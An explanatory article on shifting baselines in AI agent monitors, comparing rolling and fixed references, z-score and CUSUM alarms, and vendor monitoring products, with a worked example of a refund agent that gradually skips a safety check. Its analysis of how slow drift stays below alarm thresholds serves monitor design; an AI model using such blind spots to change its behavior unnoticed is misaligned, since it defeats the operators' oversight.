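# Shifting baselines in monitors that compare an AI agent with its own recent behavior

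## How a monitor can use an agent's own past to define normal

A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that changes along with the thing being measured. The term comes from fisheries science. In AI monitoring, it describes what happens when a monitor compares an agent's behavior with its own recent behavior, so that a slow change in the agent also changes the standard. An agent here is an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as calling tools or writing files, and sees the results. A monitor is a program, model or person that watches an agent and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

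An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. For each request, the agent looks up the order, reads the shop's refund policy, and then pays or refuses. Nobody at the shop has time to read thousands of these exchanges a week, so a monitoring program checks the agent's records and alerts a member of staff when the agent behaves oddly. Someone has to define "oddly", and the easiest definition is "unlike what this agent usually does".

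### From a record to an alarm

Tool calls are the easiest thing to record. A monitor can log which tools the agent used, in what order and with what inputs. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes twelve measures for a monitor to track, including how often an agent picks each tool, the order of its calls, the length of its answers and the share of cases in which a human has to step in.

The shop could also track approval rates, either the share of refund requests the agent grants or the share of the agent's proposals that a human approves. The second rate depends on the human as well as the agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the early and late reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. A monitor that recorded only approvals would show the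 rise but not whether the code or the reviewers had changed.

A monitor can also track the scores that a person or an LLM judge (a language model that evaluates another AI system's output) gives each answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers ready-made evaluators for correctness, choice of tools, helpfulness and safety. Finally, anyone with access to the model itself can record its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

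Whatever the measure, the monitor usually computes the average and standard deviation of a baseline, the record of behavior that it treats as normal. It then expresses each new observation as a z-score, the distance from that average in standard deviations. Suppose the refund agent averaged 3.0 checks per request over the baseline period, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.2. A day with an average of 2.5 checks has a z-score of −2.5. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three, so this day would produce a warning. A lower threshold catches more problems but also raises more false alarms.

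Some monitors combine several measures and raise an alarm only if a deviation persists. Rath's design combines its twelve measures into one stability score between 0 and 1, computes it over windows of 50 interactions, and raises an alarm when the score is below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

### Which stretch of the past counts as normal

All of this depends on which past behavior the monitor averages to set its baseline. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of research on changes in the process that generates a data stream, distinguishes reference windows by how they move. A fixed window holds the same sample until someone resets it. A sliding window keeps its length and moves forward as data arrive. A growing window keeps its starting point and adds all later data.

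In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested both main variants in drift detectors for an online retailer. The moving version compares a block of new observations with the block of equal length just before it, and both blocks advance together. The fixed version compares each new block with the same set of observations, collected before any drift began.

For agents, the moving version is a rolling baseline, which is computed from the agent's most recent behavior and updated continually. The static version is a fixed reference, a standard of comparison that the agent's later behavior cannot change. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) describes the simplest way to build one, which is to collect every observation during a probationary period and add none afterward. A growing window keeps the old data but is not a fixed reference, because new behavior keeps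 entering it and eventually outweighs the old.

From here on, drift means a gradual change in behavior, whether harmful or harmless, though the survey literature also uses the word for sudden jumps. Some drift is legitimate change, which the people responsible want or accept. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, the agent should approve more refunds. But the approval rate would also rise if the agent had stopped reading the dates, and a monitor can't tell the two cases apart from the rate alone.

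A rolling baseline handles legitimate change well because it adapts to new behavior, but it adapts to any other change in the same way. After the monitor checks an observation, it adds that observation to the baseline used for later checks. Drifted behavior can therefore enter the baseline and make further drift look normal, which is called reference contamination.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) analyzes a monitor whose baseline is a rolling window of the last *w* observations. If the monitored number jumps by a fixed amount and stays there, the probability of an alarm can exceed the ordinary false-alarm rate only during the *w* steps after the jump. Once the window lies entirely after the jump, the probability returns to that rate, however large the jump was. This happens because a z-score subtracts the baseline's average, so an amount added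 to both the new observation and every observation in the window cancels out. The proof assumes that observations are independent and come from one stable distribution on each side of the jump. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that neither real systems nor their own simulation satisfies these assumptions, though the cancellation does not depend on them.

A monitor has one window in which to detect a sudden jump before it becomes part of the baseline. A slow change is harder to detect because each window contains only a little of it, and the baseline already includes part of the rest. Changing the window's length only partly solves this problem. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows suit sudden drift but may miss gradual change, while large ones may miss rapid drift. With a longer window, the baseline also still absorbs the change, but later.

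A monitor with a frozen baseline can raise alarms about legitimate learning, as a simulation by Helm and colleagues shows. Five agents with memories questioned one another on 50 topics, and the correct answers on 10 of them changed over time. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing topics, so the agents had to change to stay accurate. The researchers then monitored a single number summarizing the state of the whole group. With a baseline frozen after an initial calibration, the monitor raised repeated alarms as the group learned. With a rolling window of 200 steps, the number stayed largely within its limits. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow harmful change. They have shown this dilemma for the two standard designs but haven't proved the general claim.

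### Why change accumulates in an agent

An agent's behavior often depends on its earlier output, because that output becomes part of its later input.

An agent's past errors can affect its later behavior most directly through the conversation history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one turn at a time and asked for a running total. To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of a faulty one, they inserted wrong answers into the history at a rate they chose. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of inserted errors rose. Larger models were no less susceptible to these errors. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected, which limits how far the result applies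 to current agents, since many run on such models.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found something similar when seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions. More than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

Memory files carry influence further, from one task to the next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can survive the deletion of its source. An agent draws a faulty rule from past work and stores it. The rule shapes the agent's next actions, which are logged. Deleting the rule leaves those logs in place, so when the agent later reviews them for lessons, it infers the same rule again. In the refund case, a note reading "regular customers rarely need an order check" would lead the agent to issue a run of unchecked refunds, which would then look like evidence that checks are unnecessary.

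*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives evidence for the middle step, from memory to action. Biased memories led agents to enter worse values in their tool calls in every model tested, while neutral memories rarely did.

None of this makes deterioration inevitable. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models on chains of steps in which each step compressed its result into the memory for the next. In the longest chains, one planted error corrupted about seven of the eight later steps. The same chains without a planted error produced no wrong steps, so repetition alone did not create errors. The damage came from memories that had dropped the original source. Memory can also improve an agent. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, on simulated household tasks, an agent with a store of its past attempts succeeded 41.6% of the time, against 29.3% for a standard agent without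 one. On a set of science tasks, the same model with both past attempts and inferred rules in memory did slightly worse than the standard agent, 7.2% against 9.4%. The same loop lets errors accumulate and lets an agent learn, so a monitor's designers should expect both drift and legitimate change.

### A separate loop in the monitor

An agent's output yesterday changes what it does today. A rolling baseline adds a second loop, in which the same output also changes what the monitor counts as normal today. The two loops are easy to confuse because both run on the agent's outputs.

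A monitor's baseline can shift even if the agent has no memory, and an agent's errors can accumulate through its memory even if the baseline is fixed. An agent without memory can still drift for outside reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several: user prompts, the model itself, the document retrieval system, the available tools, user feedback, and the refusal policy. If the refund agent's supplier adjusts the underlying model a little every week, a rolling baseline will follow those adjustments even though the agent remembers nothing. If the agent has a memory and the monitor uses a fixed reference, the agent's errors may accumulate, but its distance from the reference grows with them, so the alarm may go off.

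The problem is worst when both loops run. The agent's habits reinforce themselves and the monitor raises no alarm, so nobody corrects the agent's memory. Repairing one loop also does not repair the other. If the shop wipes the agent's memory and the agent goes back to checking every order, the restored behavior will look abnormal against a contaminated baseline and may trigger the monitor's first alarm in months.

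### Pauly's fisheries

The phrase "shifting baseline" goes back to *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (Pauly, 1995). In it, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measured losses against the stocks at the start of its own career. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation began work, and the new scientists took that lower level as their standard. The profession could miss most of the decline even if each scientist measured accurately, because no one compared current stocks with those from far enough back. In a later article in The Solutions Journal, Pauly called this a form of collective amnesia.

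What carries over to monitors is the structure: a series of short comparisons, each of them correct, and none that spans the whole change. The timing is quite different. Pauly's baseline moves between generations and holds still during a career, while a rolling baseline can move within days and never holds still. The causes differ as well. Old fish stocks often left only anecdotes behind, hence the title of the article. An agent's early behavior may sit complete in a log that the monitor's window no longer covers, so that recovering the old standard is a matter of keeping the log and deciding to use it. And a shrinking fish stock is plainly a loss, whereas an agent's drift may be an improvement. (Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standard, is a different parallel, since it concerns people who have the evidence and reinterpret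 it.)

### "Did something just change?" and "Is this acceptable?"

Suppose that for months the refund agent has steadily paid one request in five without looking up the order. Every day's z-score is close to zero, so a correctly working monitor raises no alert even though the shop is losing money.

Factory engineers have long distinguished between whether a process has changed and whether its product is good. Prins, in *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*, describes statistical process control as comparing what is happening today with what happened previously, which shows whether something has just changed. Engineers call the ability to make a good product capability, which the textbook chapter *Process Capability* defines by specification limits, often set by engineering tolerances or customers' needs. A machine that cuts every rod a centimeter short is stable, but its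 rods are still too short. Quality Magazine notes that with an incapable process, "even in-control product may not be satisfactory".

A rolling baseline addresses only whether an agent's behavior has changed recently. Drift detection in general is limited in the same way. Hinder and colleagues ask whether and when drift occurs, how severe it is, where in the data it lies, and what exactly happened, but not whether anyone should be concerned about it.

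A fixed reference lets a monitor compare an agent with older behavior, but a difference from that reference is not necessarily a fault. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested a detector with a frozen reference on 45 batches of fault-free data, and the detector raised an alarm on 29 of them. All 29 were among the 30 batches where demand differed from the reference conditions, and there were no alarms on the 15 where it matched. The detector had correctly identified a change in conditions. Likewise, a frozen record of the refund agent's first month can show that the agent has changed since then, but it can show that the agent has become worse only if someone examined that month and found it good.

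Judging whether an agent's behavior is acceptable requires a standard from outside its own record, such as a rule that the agent must look up an order before refunding it. But *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) argues that an agent can follow every rule about individual actions while the overall mix of its actions moves far from what its operators approved. For instance, the shop may permit refunds without a photograph of the damaged item and still not want the agent to stop asking for photographs. To catch that change, someone has to decide how often the agent should ask and record the number where the agent's own behavior cannot alter it.

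## A calculated example: a refund agent that slowly stops checking

This invented example uses round numbers to illustrate how much a rolling baseline can miss. Before the refund agent pays, the shop requires it to make a second check, that the shop hasn't already refunded the order. The agent skips this check on 2% of refunds, which the shop accepts. Then the share starts to rise by 0.1 percentage points a day, so on day *t* of the rise the agent skips the check on 2 + 0.1*t* percent of refunds, plus or minus some daily noise.

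The noise is independent from day to day, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 point. The monitor calculates the average and standard deviation of the share over the previous 28 days and raises an alarm when today's share is at least three standard deviations above that average. The 28 days before the rise were all normal.

Public health agencies have long used monitors like this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used one called C1 to look for disease outbreaks. C1 is the same as the refund monitor, except that its window is 7 days instead of 28. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) give its formula in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*.

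### How far the average lags behind

The newest reading in the window is one day old and the oldest is 28 days old, so their average age is 14.5 days. In 14.5 days the share rises by 1.45 points. For a drift of *s* points a day and a window of *n* days, the expected gap between today's reading and the rolling average is

*s*(*n* + 1)/2.

This formula does not include the day number, so once the window contains only days from the rise, the gap stays at 1.45 points, even on day 300.

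The rise also increases the standard deviation by which the monitor divides the gap. Readings that climb steadily differ from one another even without noise. The squared distances of the numbers 1 to *n* from their average add up to *n*(*n*² − 1)/12. Dividing by *n* − 1, as the usual sample variance does, gives *n*(*n* + 1)/12. The expected variance of the window is therefore

noise variance + *s*²*n*(*n* + 1)/12,

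which here is 1 + 0.68 = 1.68. The standard deviation is 1.29 points instead of 1, and the z-score settles near 1.45/1.29, or about 1.1.

The expected z-score reaches about 1.1 within the first four weeks and stays there. By day 300, the agent is skipping the second check on 32% of refunds, sixteen times the original share, but the expected z-score is still too low to trigger even the warning AWS suggests at two standard deviations.

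A monitor with a fixed launch baseline (average 2, standard deviation 1) has an expected z-score of 0.1*t on day t, which reaches 3 on day 30 and 30 on day 300. Noise will usually trigger the first alarm sooner, and the chance of an alarm by day 19 is better than even.

Noise will sometimes trigger the rolling monitor too. If the readings are normally distributed, it raises an alarm on roughly one day in 60 during the rise, compared with one in 300 for a steady agent. A year of logs would probably contain a few alarms, mostly isolated, and anyone who investigated one would find a day slightly worse than the month before. A rule that requires several bad readings in a row, like the one in Rath's design, would remove nearly all of these alarms.

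The assumption of constant noise favors the rolling monitor. If the noise came only from chance variation among about 200 refunds a day, its standard deviation would rise from 1 percentage point at a share of 2% to 3.3 points at 32%. The rolling z-score would then fall to about 0.4.

If the shop repaired the agent on day 301 and the share went straight back to 2%, the monitor would react much more strongly, with a z-score of about −22.

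### A ceiling on the score

It seems natural that a faster rise would eventually trigger the alarm. But a faster rise increases both the gap and the standard deviation. Without noise, both are proportional to *s*, so *s* cancels when the monitor divides one by the other:

*z* = √3 · √((*n* + 1)/*n*).

For a 28-day window, this is about 1.8. Once the whole window lies on a straight rise, the expected z-score cannot exceed that value, however steep the rise. Noise adds to the variance, which lowers the z-score. At 1 point a day, ten times the original speed, the z-score settles at 1.75. At that speed, chance alarms also nearly disappear, because the daily noise is small compared with the window's standard deviation of more than 8 points. A rise that keeps accelerating can exceed 1.8.

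A steep rise can still trigger an alarm at the start, while most of the window is flat and its standard deviation is close to 1. At 1 point a day, the expected z-score passes 3 on day 4, peaks at about 3.3, and is below 3 again from day 9, so an alarm is likely for five days. For the expected z-score to reach 3, the rise has to begin at about 0.8 points a day or more, eight times the speed in the example. The refund agent's drift is of the kind that *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* calls incremental, in which the intermediate steps may not be statistically significant.

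### A sudden jump

A sudden change exposes a weakness in the rolling monitor that is the opposite of the fixed baseline's. If the share jumps from 2% to 6% overnight and stays there, the rolling monitor's z-score is 4.0 on the first day. On the second day, one of the 28 baseline readings is a 6, which raises both the average and the standard deviation, and the z-score falls to 3.1. On the third day it is 2.6 and the alarm stops. After 28 days it is zero. These figures leave daily noise out of the readings but keep the 1 it contributes to the variance.

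*Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in charts that track forecast errors. When consecutive readings are positively correlated, the chance of catching a shift is high on the first reading after it, then drops as the forecasts adapt.

The fixed monitor's z-score is 4 every day, so it raises alarms indefinitely.

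Which monitor is better depends on why the share jumped. If a software update broke the tool that performs the second check, two days of alarms may be all the warning the shop gets, and staff could miss them over a long weekend. If the shop had decided to waive the check on small refunds, those two days of alarms are a minor nuisance, but the fixed monitor keeps raising alarms about an approved change until someone gives it a new baseline, and staff may start to ignore it.

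### Adding up small deviations

The best repair for a monitor that misses small changes is to let them accumulate. A CUSUM, or cumulative-sum test, does this with a running total. Each day it adds the deviation from the reference, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it would be negative:

*U*ₜ = max(0, *U*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ − *k*).

Here *d*ₜ is the day's deviation and *k* is the allowance, both in standard deviations of the noise. The test raises an alarm when *U* exceeds a limit *h*. Chance deviations mostly cancel out or fall within the allowance, while a small but persistent deviation accumulates in *U*.

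The example uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance to half the shift one wants to detect, and gives 0.5 as a common default. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) reports that a limit of 4 standard deviations is common, and *Early Detection of PRRSV Outbreaks in Breeding Herds*, a study of a pig virus, used 5 as one of its settings.

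A CUSUM still needs a reference to measure deviations from, and two fields that use the test choose it differently. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that quality engineers typically use a target value or an average from a preliminary set of data, while researchers who study drift in machine learning most often use the average of all observations so far. A third option is to keep the 28-day rolling average and add up the deviations from it.

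The table gives the day of the first alarm for each choice, without noise. In every case the change follows 28 normal days.

| Reference for the CUSUM | Rise of 0.1 points a day | Rise of 0.02 points a day | Lasting jump of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed launch baseline | day 15 | day 47 | day 11 |
| Average of all past days | day 17 | day 64 | day 18 |
| Average of previous 28 days | day 18 | never | never |

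The CUSUM improves detection of the original rise. The rolling gap settles at 1.45, and subtracting the allowance of 0.5 leaves 0.95 to add to the total each day. With a rolling average, the alarm comes only three days later than with the launch baseline. If staff reset the total after each alarm, it passes the limit again every six days while the rise lasts.

The slower rise, 0.02 points a day, produces a rolling gap of only 0.29 points. This is less than the allowance, so the drift alone never raises the total above zero. Noise would still push the total over the limit occasionally, and more often than for a steady agent. With a 28-day window, the same is true of any rise up to about 0.034 points a day, which adds about 12 points in a year. A smaller allowance would catch slower rises but cause more false alarms, and it would still miss the slowest rises.

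The result for the jump is perhaps more surprising, because an allowance of 0.5 is meant for a shift of exactly this size. The rolling gap starts at 1 point and shrinks as the new readings enter the window. After two weeks it has fallen to the allowance, so the total stops growing at only 3.75. If the 0.1-point rise leveled off at 32%, the alarms would also stop, because the gap would close within four weeks even though the agent was still skipping nearly a third of its checks.

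With the launch baseline, the deviation keeps growing by 0.02 points a day. It exceeds the allowance after day 25, and the total passes 5 on day 47, when the share is still only 2.9%. This is the strongest result in the comparison, but it depends on an accurate launch average. An average over 28 noisy days has a standard error of 0.19 points. An estimate that is too low by that much adds the same amount to each day's deviation, which uses up more than a third of the allowance.

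Errors in the estimated variance can also change how often a monitor raises false alarms. *Nonparametric CUSUM Charts for Circular Data* (Lombard, Hawkins and Potgieter, 2017) cites a realistic case in which using an estimated variance changed the average time between false alarms by a factor of about 100. A fixed reference keeps any error in its estimates, so the launch period should be long as well as clean.

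### Longer windows and full histories

The other obvious repair is a longer window. The next table applies the same formulas to four window lengths. The third column gives the z-score after the rise has filled the window, and the last gives the speed a rise must exceed before a CUSUM on rolling gaps starts to build up.

| Window | Gap on the 0.1-point rise | Settled z-score | Days of alarm after a 4-point jump | Speed needed for the CUSUM, points a day |
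|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 28 days | 1.45 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.034 |
| 90 days | 4.55 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.011 |
| 365 days | 18.3 | 1.7 | 16 | 0.003 |

A longer window greatly increases the gap but hardly improves the settled z-score, because the window's standard deviation grows almost as fast. It helps the CUSUM more, because the CUSUM scales the gap by the noise rather than by the window's standard deviation. Anyone who lengthens the window to catch slow drift should probably change the test too.

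A long window gives a z-score monitor more time before the rise fills it. If a 365-day window contains only normal days when the 0.1-point rise begins, the expected z-score passes 3 around day 38 and stays above it until about day 102, so alarms are likely for more than two months. After that, the z-score sinks toward 1.7. The shop would also need a year of clean records before it could start, and every approved change would take a year to leave the baseline.

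The field evidence for longer windows comes from tests with one-day increases, so it has little bearing on how windows of different lengths would handle a slow rise. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) added artificial cases to real counts of clinic and hospital visits and measured how often a rolling monitor detected them. In one comparison using emergency department data, a 7-day window detected 50.4% of the additions, a 14-day window 58.7% and a 28-day window 62.8%, with the same overall rate of alerts. They attribute the gain to a more accurate and stable standard deviation.

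The same monitor leaves the two days before the test day out of its baseline so that the start of an outbreak does not contaminate it. This helps only a little with slow drift. In the refund example, a two-day break between the baseline and the test day increases the gap to 1.65 points and the z-score to 1.3. The break would have to be 25 days long to bring the expected z-score to 3, and a rise half as fast would then still score only 1.8.

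When a monitor compares the agent with its full history instead of a recent window, the early days stay in the average, so the gap keeps growing. This is why the CUSUM on all past days caught the slowest rise in the first table. A z-score computed from the full history does much worse, because the drift also increases the standard deviation. With 28 normal days before the 0.1-point rise, the expected z-score never exceeds 1.8. With 300 normal days, it passes 3 on day 40, stays above 3 until about day 121, and then declines.

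The method therefore works better when the monitor has recorded more normal behavior before the drift begins. Li (2017), in *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes*, simulated a more elaborate CUSUM that also updates its reference with every new reading. In normally distributed data, it took about 159 readings to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation that came after 50 clean readings, and about 38 when the shift came after 300.

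Even a long clean record only delays the problem. Lombard and colleagues show that when a CUSUM's reference average keeps updating, the test goes back to looking normal after a lasting change. They therefore warn that the process should be corrected as soon as someone diagnoses a change, because the alarm will not last.

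## Production monitors: Amazon's guidance and a system with two rolling windows

Companies that sell monitoring software recommend rolling baselines anyway, mostly because a frozen baseline is impractical. Amazon makes the fullest case for them. In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, AWS advises operators to set a baseline for each agent from two to four weeks of data. The data should cover how many reasoning steps the agent takes, which tools it picks, how often it hands a case to a human and how often it finishes its task. AWS then recommends continuing to update the baseline, using weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

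### The case against a frozen baseline

AWS argues that normal behavior shifts as an agent matures, so a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". In the refund example, the agent might skip the second check more often because the shop is moving one product line at a time to a payment system that rejects duplicate refunds itself. The share would rise by 0.1 points a day as before, but the change would be legitimate. A monitor using the launch baseline would raise an alarm nearly every day from about day 50. If the agent then developed a real fault, the alarm would look the same as it had the day before.

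A frozen baseline raises constant alarms only if the agent changes or the test suits the data badly. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors against a fixed reference for 30 simulated days, on census records with no drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, averaged less than one day of alarms in 30 at every sample size. The population stability index, a measure popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with samples of 50 records, on 29 days with 100 and on fewer than two with 200. Small samples differ from any reference by chance, and a rolling reference built from equally small samples would only have added noise.

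People stop reading alarms when there are too many, as AWS warns. Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor at the US retailer Target in which an LLM judge scores product recommendations and sends the worst ones to staff. The team deployed a new version of the judge's prompt that flagged 20.3% of the recommendations in a test set instead of 24.1%, partly so that reviewers could keep up. But with the new prompt, the judge caught only 58% of the bad recommendations, down from 75%.

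False alarms do even more harm when a program acts on them. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends that a program respond to severe anomalies by saving the agent's state and revoking its credentials, and that more than one person approve the agent's return. A stale baseline could therefore lead the program to shut down a healthy agent, and so could a contaminated one. The repaired refund agent, with its z-score of about −22, would be the most extreme anomaly of the year for any monitor that flags both increases and decreases.

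### Which drifts Amazon's baselines catch

AWS also claims that updated baselines catch gradual drift, such as a slowly rising escalation rate, that static thresholds miss. This is true of some faster changes. If an agent's escalation rate goes from 5% to 9% within a few days, a rolling monitor may well flag it, while a fixed threshold of 20% won't. But a fixed threshold is better at catching a slow rise. The refund agent would cross a fixed threshold of 10% on day 80, while its expected z-score against a 28-day rolling baseline would stay near 1.1.

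Amazon uses "weekly" and "monthly" for both the length of the window and the schedule of updates. A monitor could therefore move its window forward every day, or it could keep the baseline fixed and replace it once a week or once a month. This choice makes a large difference to how slow a rise the monitor can detect. The table gives the slowest rise for which the expected z-score reaches 3, using the refund agent's noise (a standard deviation of 1 point).

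| Baseline | Slowest rise, points a day | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, moved every day | 2.0 | only at the start of the rise |
| 7 days, replaced every 7 days | 0.4 | before each update |
| 28 days, moved every day | 0.8 | only at the start of the rise |
| 28 days, replaced every 7 days | 0.26 | only in the first weeks |
| 28 days, replaced every 28 days | 0.09 | before each update |

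The last row is the best case for Amazon's claim. Just before each update, the average reading in the baseline is 41.5 days old, so the refund agent's rise of 0.1 points a day produces a gap of 4.15 points and a z-score of 3.2. The expected z-score is above 3 for the last three days of each cycle. Then the update brings the higher readings into the baseline, and the alarm stops for almost a month. With a rise of 0.05 points a day, the expected z-score would never reach the alarm level, although the rise adds up to 18 points in a year.

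So the claim holds for drift that is fast compared with the update schedule. Operators who want to catch slower drift should update less often, but that conflicts with the reason for updating.

Amazon's tool makes the problem harder. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the tool trains a model on up to two weeks of a metric's history, learns its hourly, daily and weekly patterns as well as any upward or downward trend, and retrains as the values change. Learning the trend suits website traffic, which may grow for years, but if the model learns that skipped checks are rising, it will predict further rises, and the gap between predicted and actual values will shrink toward zero however fast they rise. AWS gives no formula for the model, so an exact limit can't be calculated from the documentation.

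An AWS blog post confirms that this tool can use at most two weeks of data, so it also can't provide the "monthly or longer" window that Amazon recommends for stable agents.

AWS describes reference contamination on its support site as a routine fault. If a metric spiked in the previous 14 days, the model includes those spikes in the expected range when it trains. Operators can exclude dates from the training data, which works for an outage or a software release because they know when it happened. To exclude a slow drift, they would first have to detect it.

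The CloudWatch documentation also shows customers how to build a simpler alarm by hand, with limits three standard deviations above and below the median of the last 60 minutes. As in the refund example, once a steady rise has lasted the full hour, the latest value is at most about 1.8 standard deviations above the median, so it never crosses the limit.

Another Amazon guide gives advice better suited to slow drift. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* tells operators to take the baseline from training data or a representative validation set, and to use control charts, change-point tests and trend analysis. The CUSUM is a control chart, and with a fixed launch baseline it detected even the slowest rise in the refund example.

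### Monitors that offer both comparisons

Other vendors offer a fixed and a moving comparison in the same product and let the customer choose. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*, which documents the monitoring service for Vertex AI, calls the fixed comparison skew and the moving one drift. Skew is a difference between production data and the model's training data. Google defines drift as a significant change in production data over time, and suggests monitoring it when the original training data isn't available. The service monitors models that work on tables of data, such as one that predicts how much a customer will spend, so it doesn't cover agents directly.

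In the older version of the service, even the baseline for drift is fixed. Google calculates it when the customer creates the monitoring job and recalculates it only if the customer updates the training dataset. The newer version, described in Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring*, lets the customer set a fixed baseline by entering a start and end date, or a moving one by entering a window and an offset.

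The sample code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* includes a one-off job that compares production data with training data and a scheduled job that compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before them. If someone copied the scheduled job to monitor a yes-or-no field that changed at the same rate as the refund agent, the two days compared would differ by 0.1 percentage points. One of Google's distance measures is the largest difference in any category's share, which would be 0.001 in each daily comparison, including the one on day 300.

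A fixed baseline doesn't help much either if the threshold is too high. The older version's default threshold is 0.3, and that field, measured the same way against a fixed baseline, would not exceed it until after day 300.

Databricks, a data-platform company, has clearer names for the two comparisons. In its *Data profiling metric tables*, "consecutive drift" compares each time window with the one before, and "baseline drift" compares it with a table that the customer supplies. Without that table, the customer gets only consecutive drift. *Monitor data and AI assets with data profiling* says that the table should hold data of acceptable quality, so an old record is suitable only if someone has judged it good. For a machine learning model, it suggests using the training or validation data.

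Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends training data as the baseline for changes in a model's inputs and validation data for changes in its predictions, because these give a "more meaningful comparison". But the ready-made setup uses recent production data as the baseline, probably because customers then don't have to supply anything. Customers who accept this default get a comparison that is worse at detecting slow drift.

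Google has also built a monitor specifically for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes two layers. The first uses statistics and small models to pick out unusual sessions, and the second examines those sessions for threats, including an agent that abandons its declared role or departs from its instructions. The second check doesn't depend on what the agent usually does, but the system could still miss slow drift because the second layer examines only the sessions that the first one flags. If the first layer learned what is usual from recent sessions, it would not flag a bad habit that had become common, and the second layer would never check that habit against the agent's instructions.

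### MOSS and its two windows

MOSS, the monitor at Target, uses rolling baselines throughout, including in a check designed specifically for slow decline. It monitors a recommendation system, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent. Every four hours, MOSS samples products, looks up what the store recommends alongside them, and has an LLM judge score each pair from 1 to 10 for relevance. Pairs that score 3 or less produce alerts. MOSS does this separately for each recommendation strategy, such as related items, substitutes and bundles of products that customers buy together.

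After each run, two checks test for drift in the average score and the alert rate (the share of pairs that score 3 or less). The first compares the latest run with the average of the last 7 days to detect abrupt changes. The second compares the 7-day average with a 30-day average to detect gradual ones. Drift in either the average score or the alert rate can trigger a warning.

| Check | Warning | Critical alert | Slowest steady fall in score that triggers a warning |
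|---|---|---|---|
| Latest run against 7 days | score down 1.5 points or alert rate up 15 percentage points | 2.5 points or 25 percentage points | 0.42 points a day |
| 7 days against 30 days | score down 1.0 point or alert rate up 10 percentage points | 2.0 points or 20 percentage points | 0.087 points a day |

The last column is calculated from the score thresholds alone. The readings in a 7-day average are 3.5 days old on average and those in a 30-day average are 15 days old, so during a steady decline the two averages differ by 11.5 days of drift. For that difference to reach 1.0 point, the score must fall by 1.0/11.5, or about 0.087, points a day. The first check compares the latest run with the 7-day average, which lags it by only about 3.6 days, so its figure is much higher. Adding the second window lowers the fastest steady decline that can go undetected by a factor of almost five.

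MOSS also avoids the ceiling on z-scores because its thresholds are in points rather than standard deviations. A steeper decline therefore always produces a bigger gap relative to the threshold.

Even so, 0.087 points a day is fast on a scale from 1 to 10, where related items averaged 5.26 in one production run. A decline just above the limit takes about 30 days to trigger the warning, and by then the score has fallen by 2.6 points. At 0.1 points a day, the warning comes after about 20 days and a fall of 2 points.

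The alert-rate warning can probably detect somewhat slower declines than the score warning can. Nesen and colleagues compared two versions of one bundle placement. One averaged 4.68 points with an alert rate of 41.6%, and the other averaged 6.93 points with an alert rate of 9.8%. The alert rate therefore fell by about 14 percentage points for each additional point of score, and the differences between the three strategies give a similar ratio. If the ratio also holds for a decline over time, the alert-rate warning would detect declines as slow as about 0.06 points a day.

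Even so, at 0.05 points a day, related items would fall from 5.26 to 2.26 in 60 days without a warning from either drift check. Staff would receive more and more alerts about individual recommendations during that time, but they would have to notice the increase themselves.

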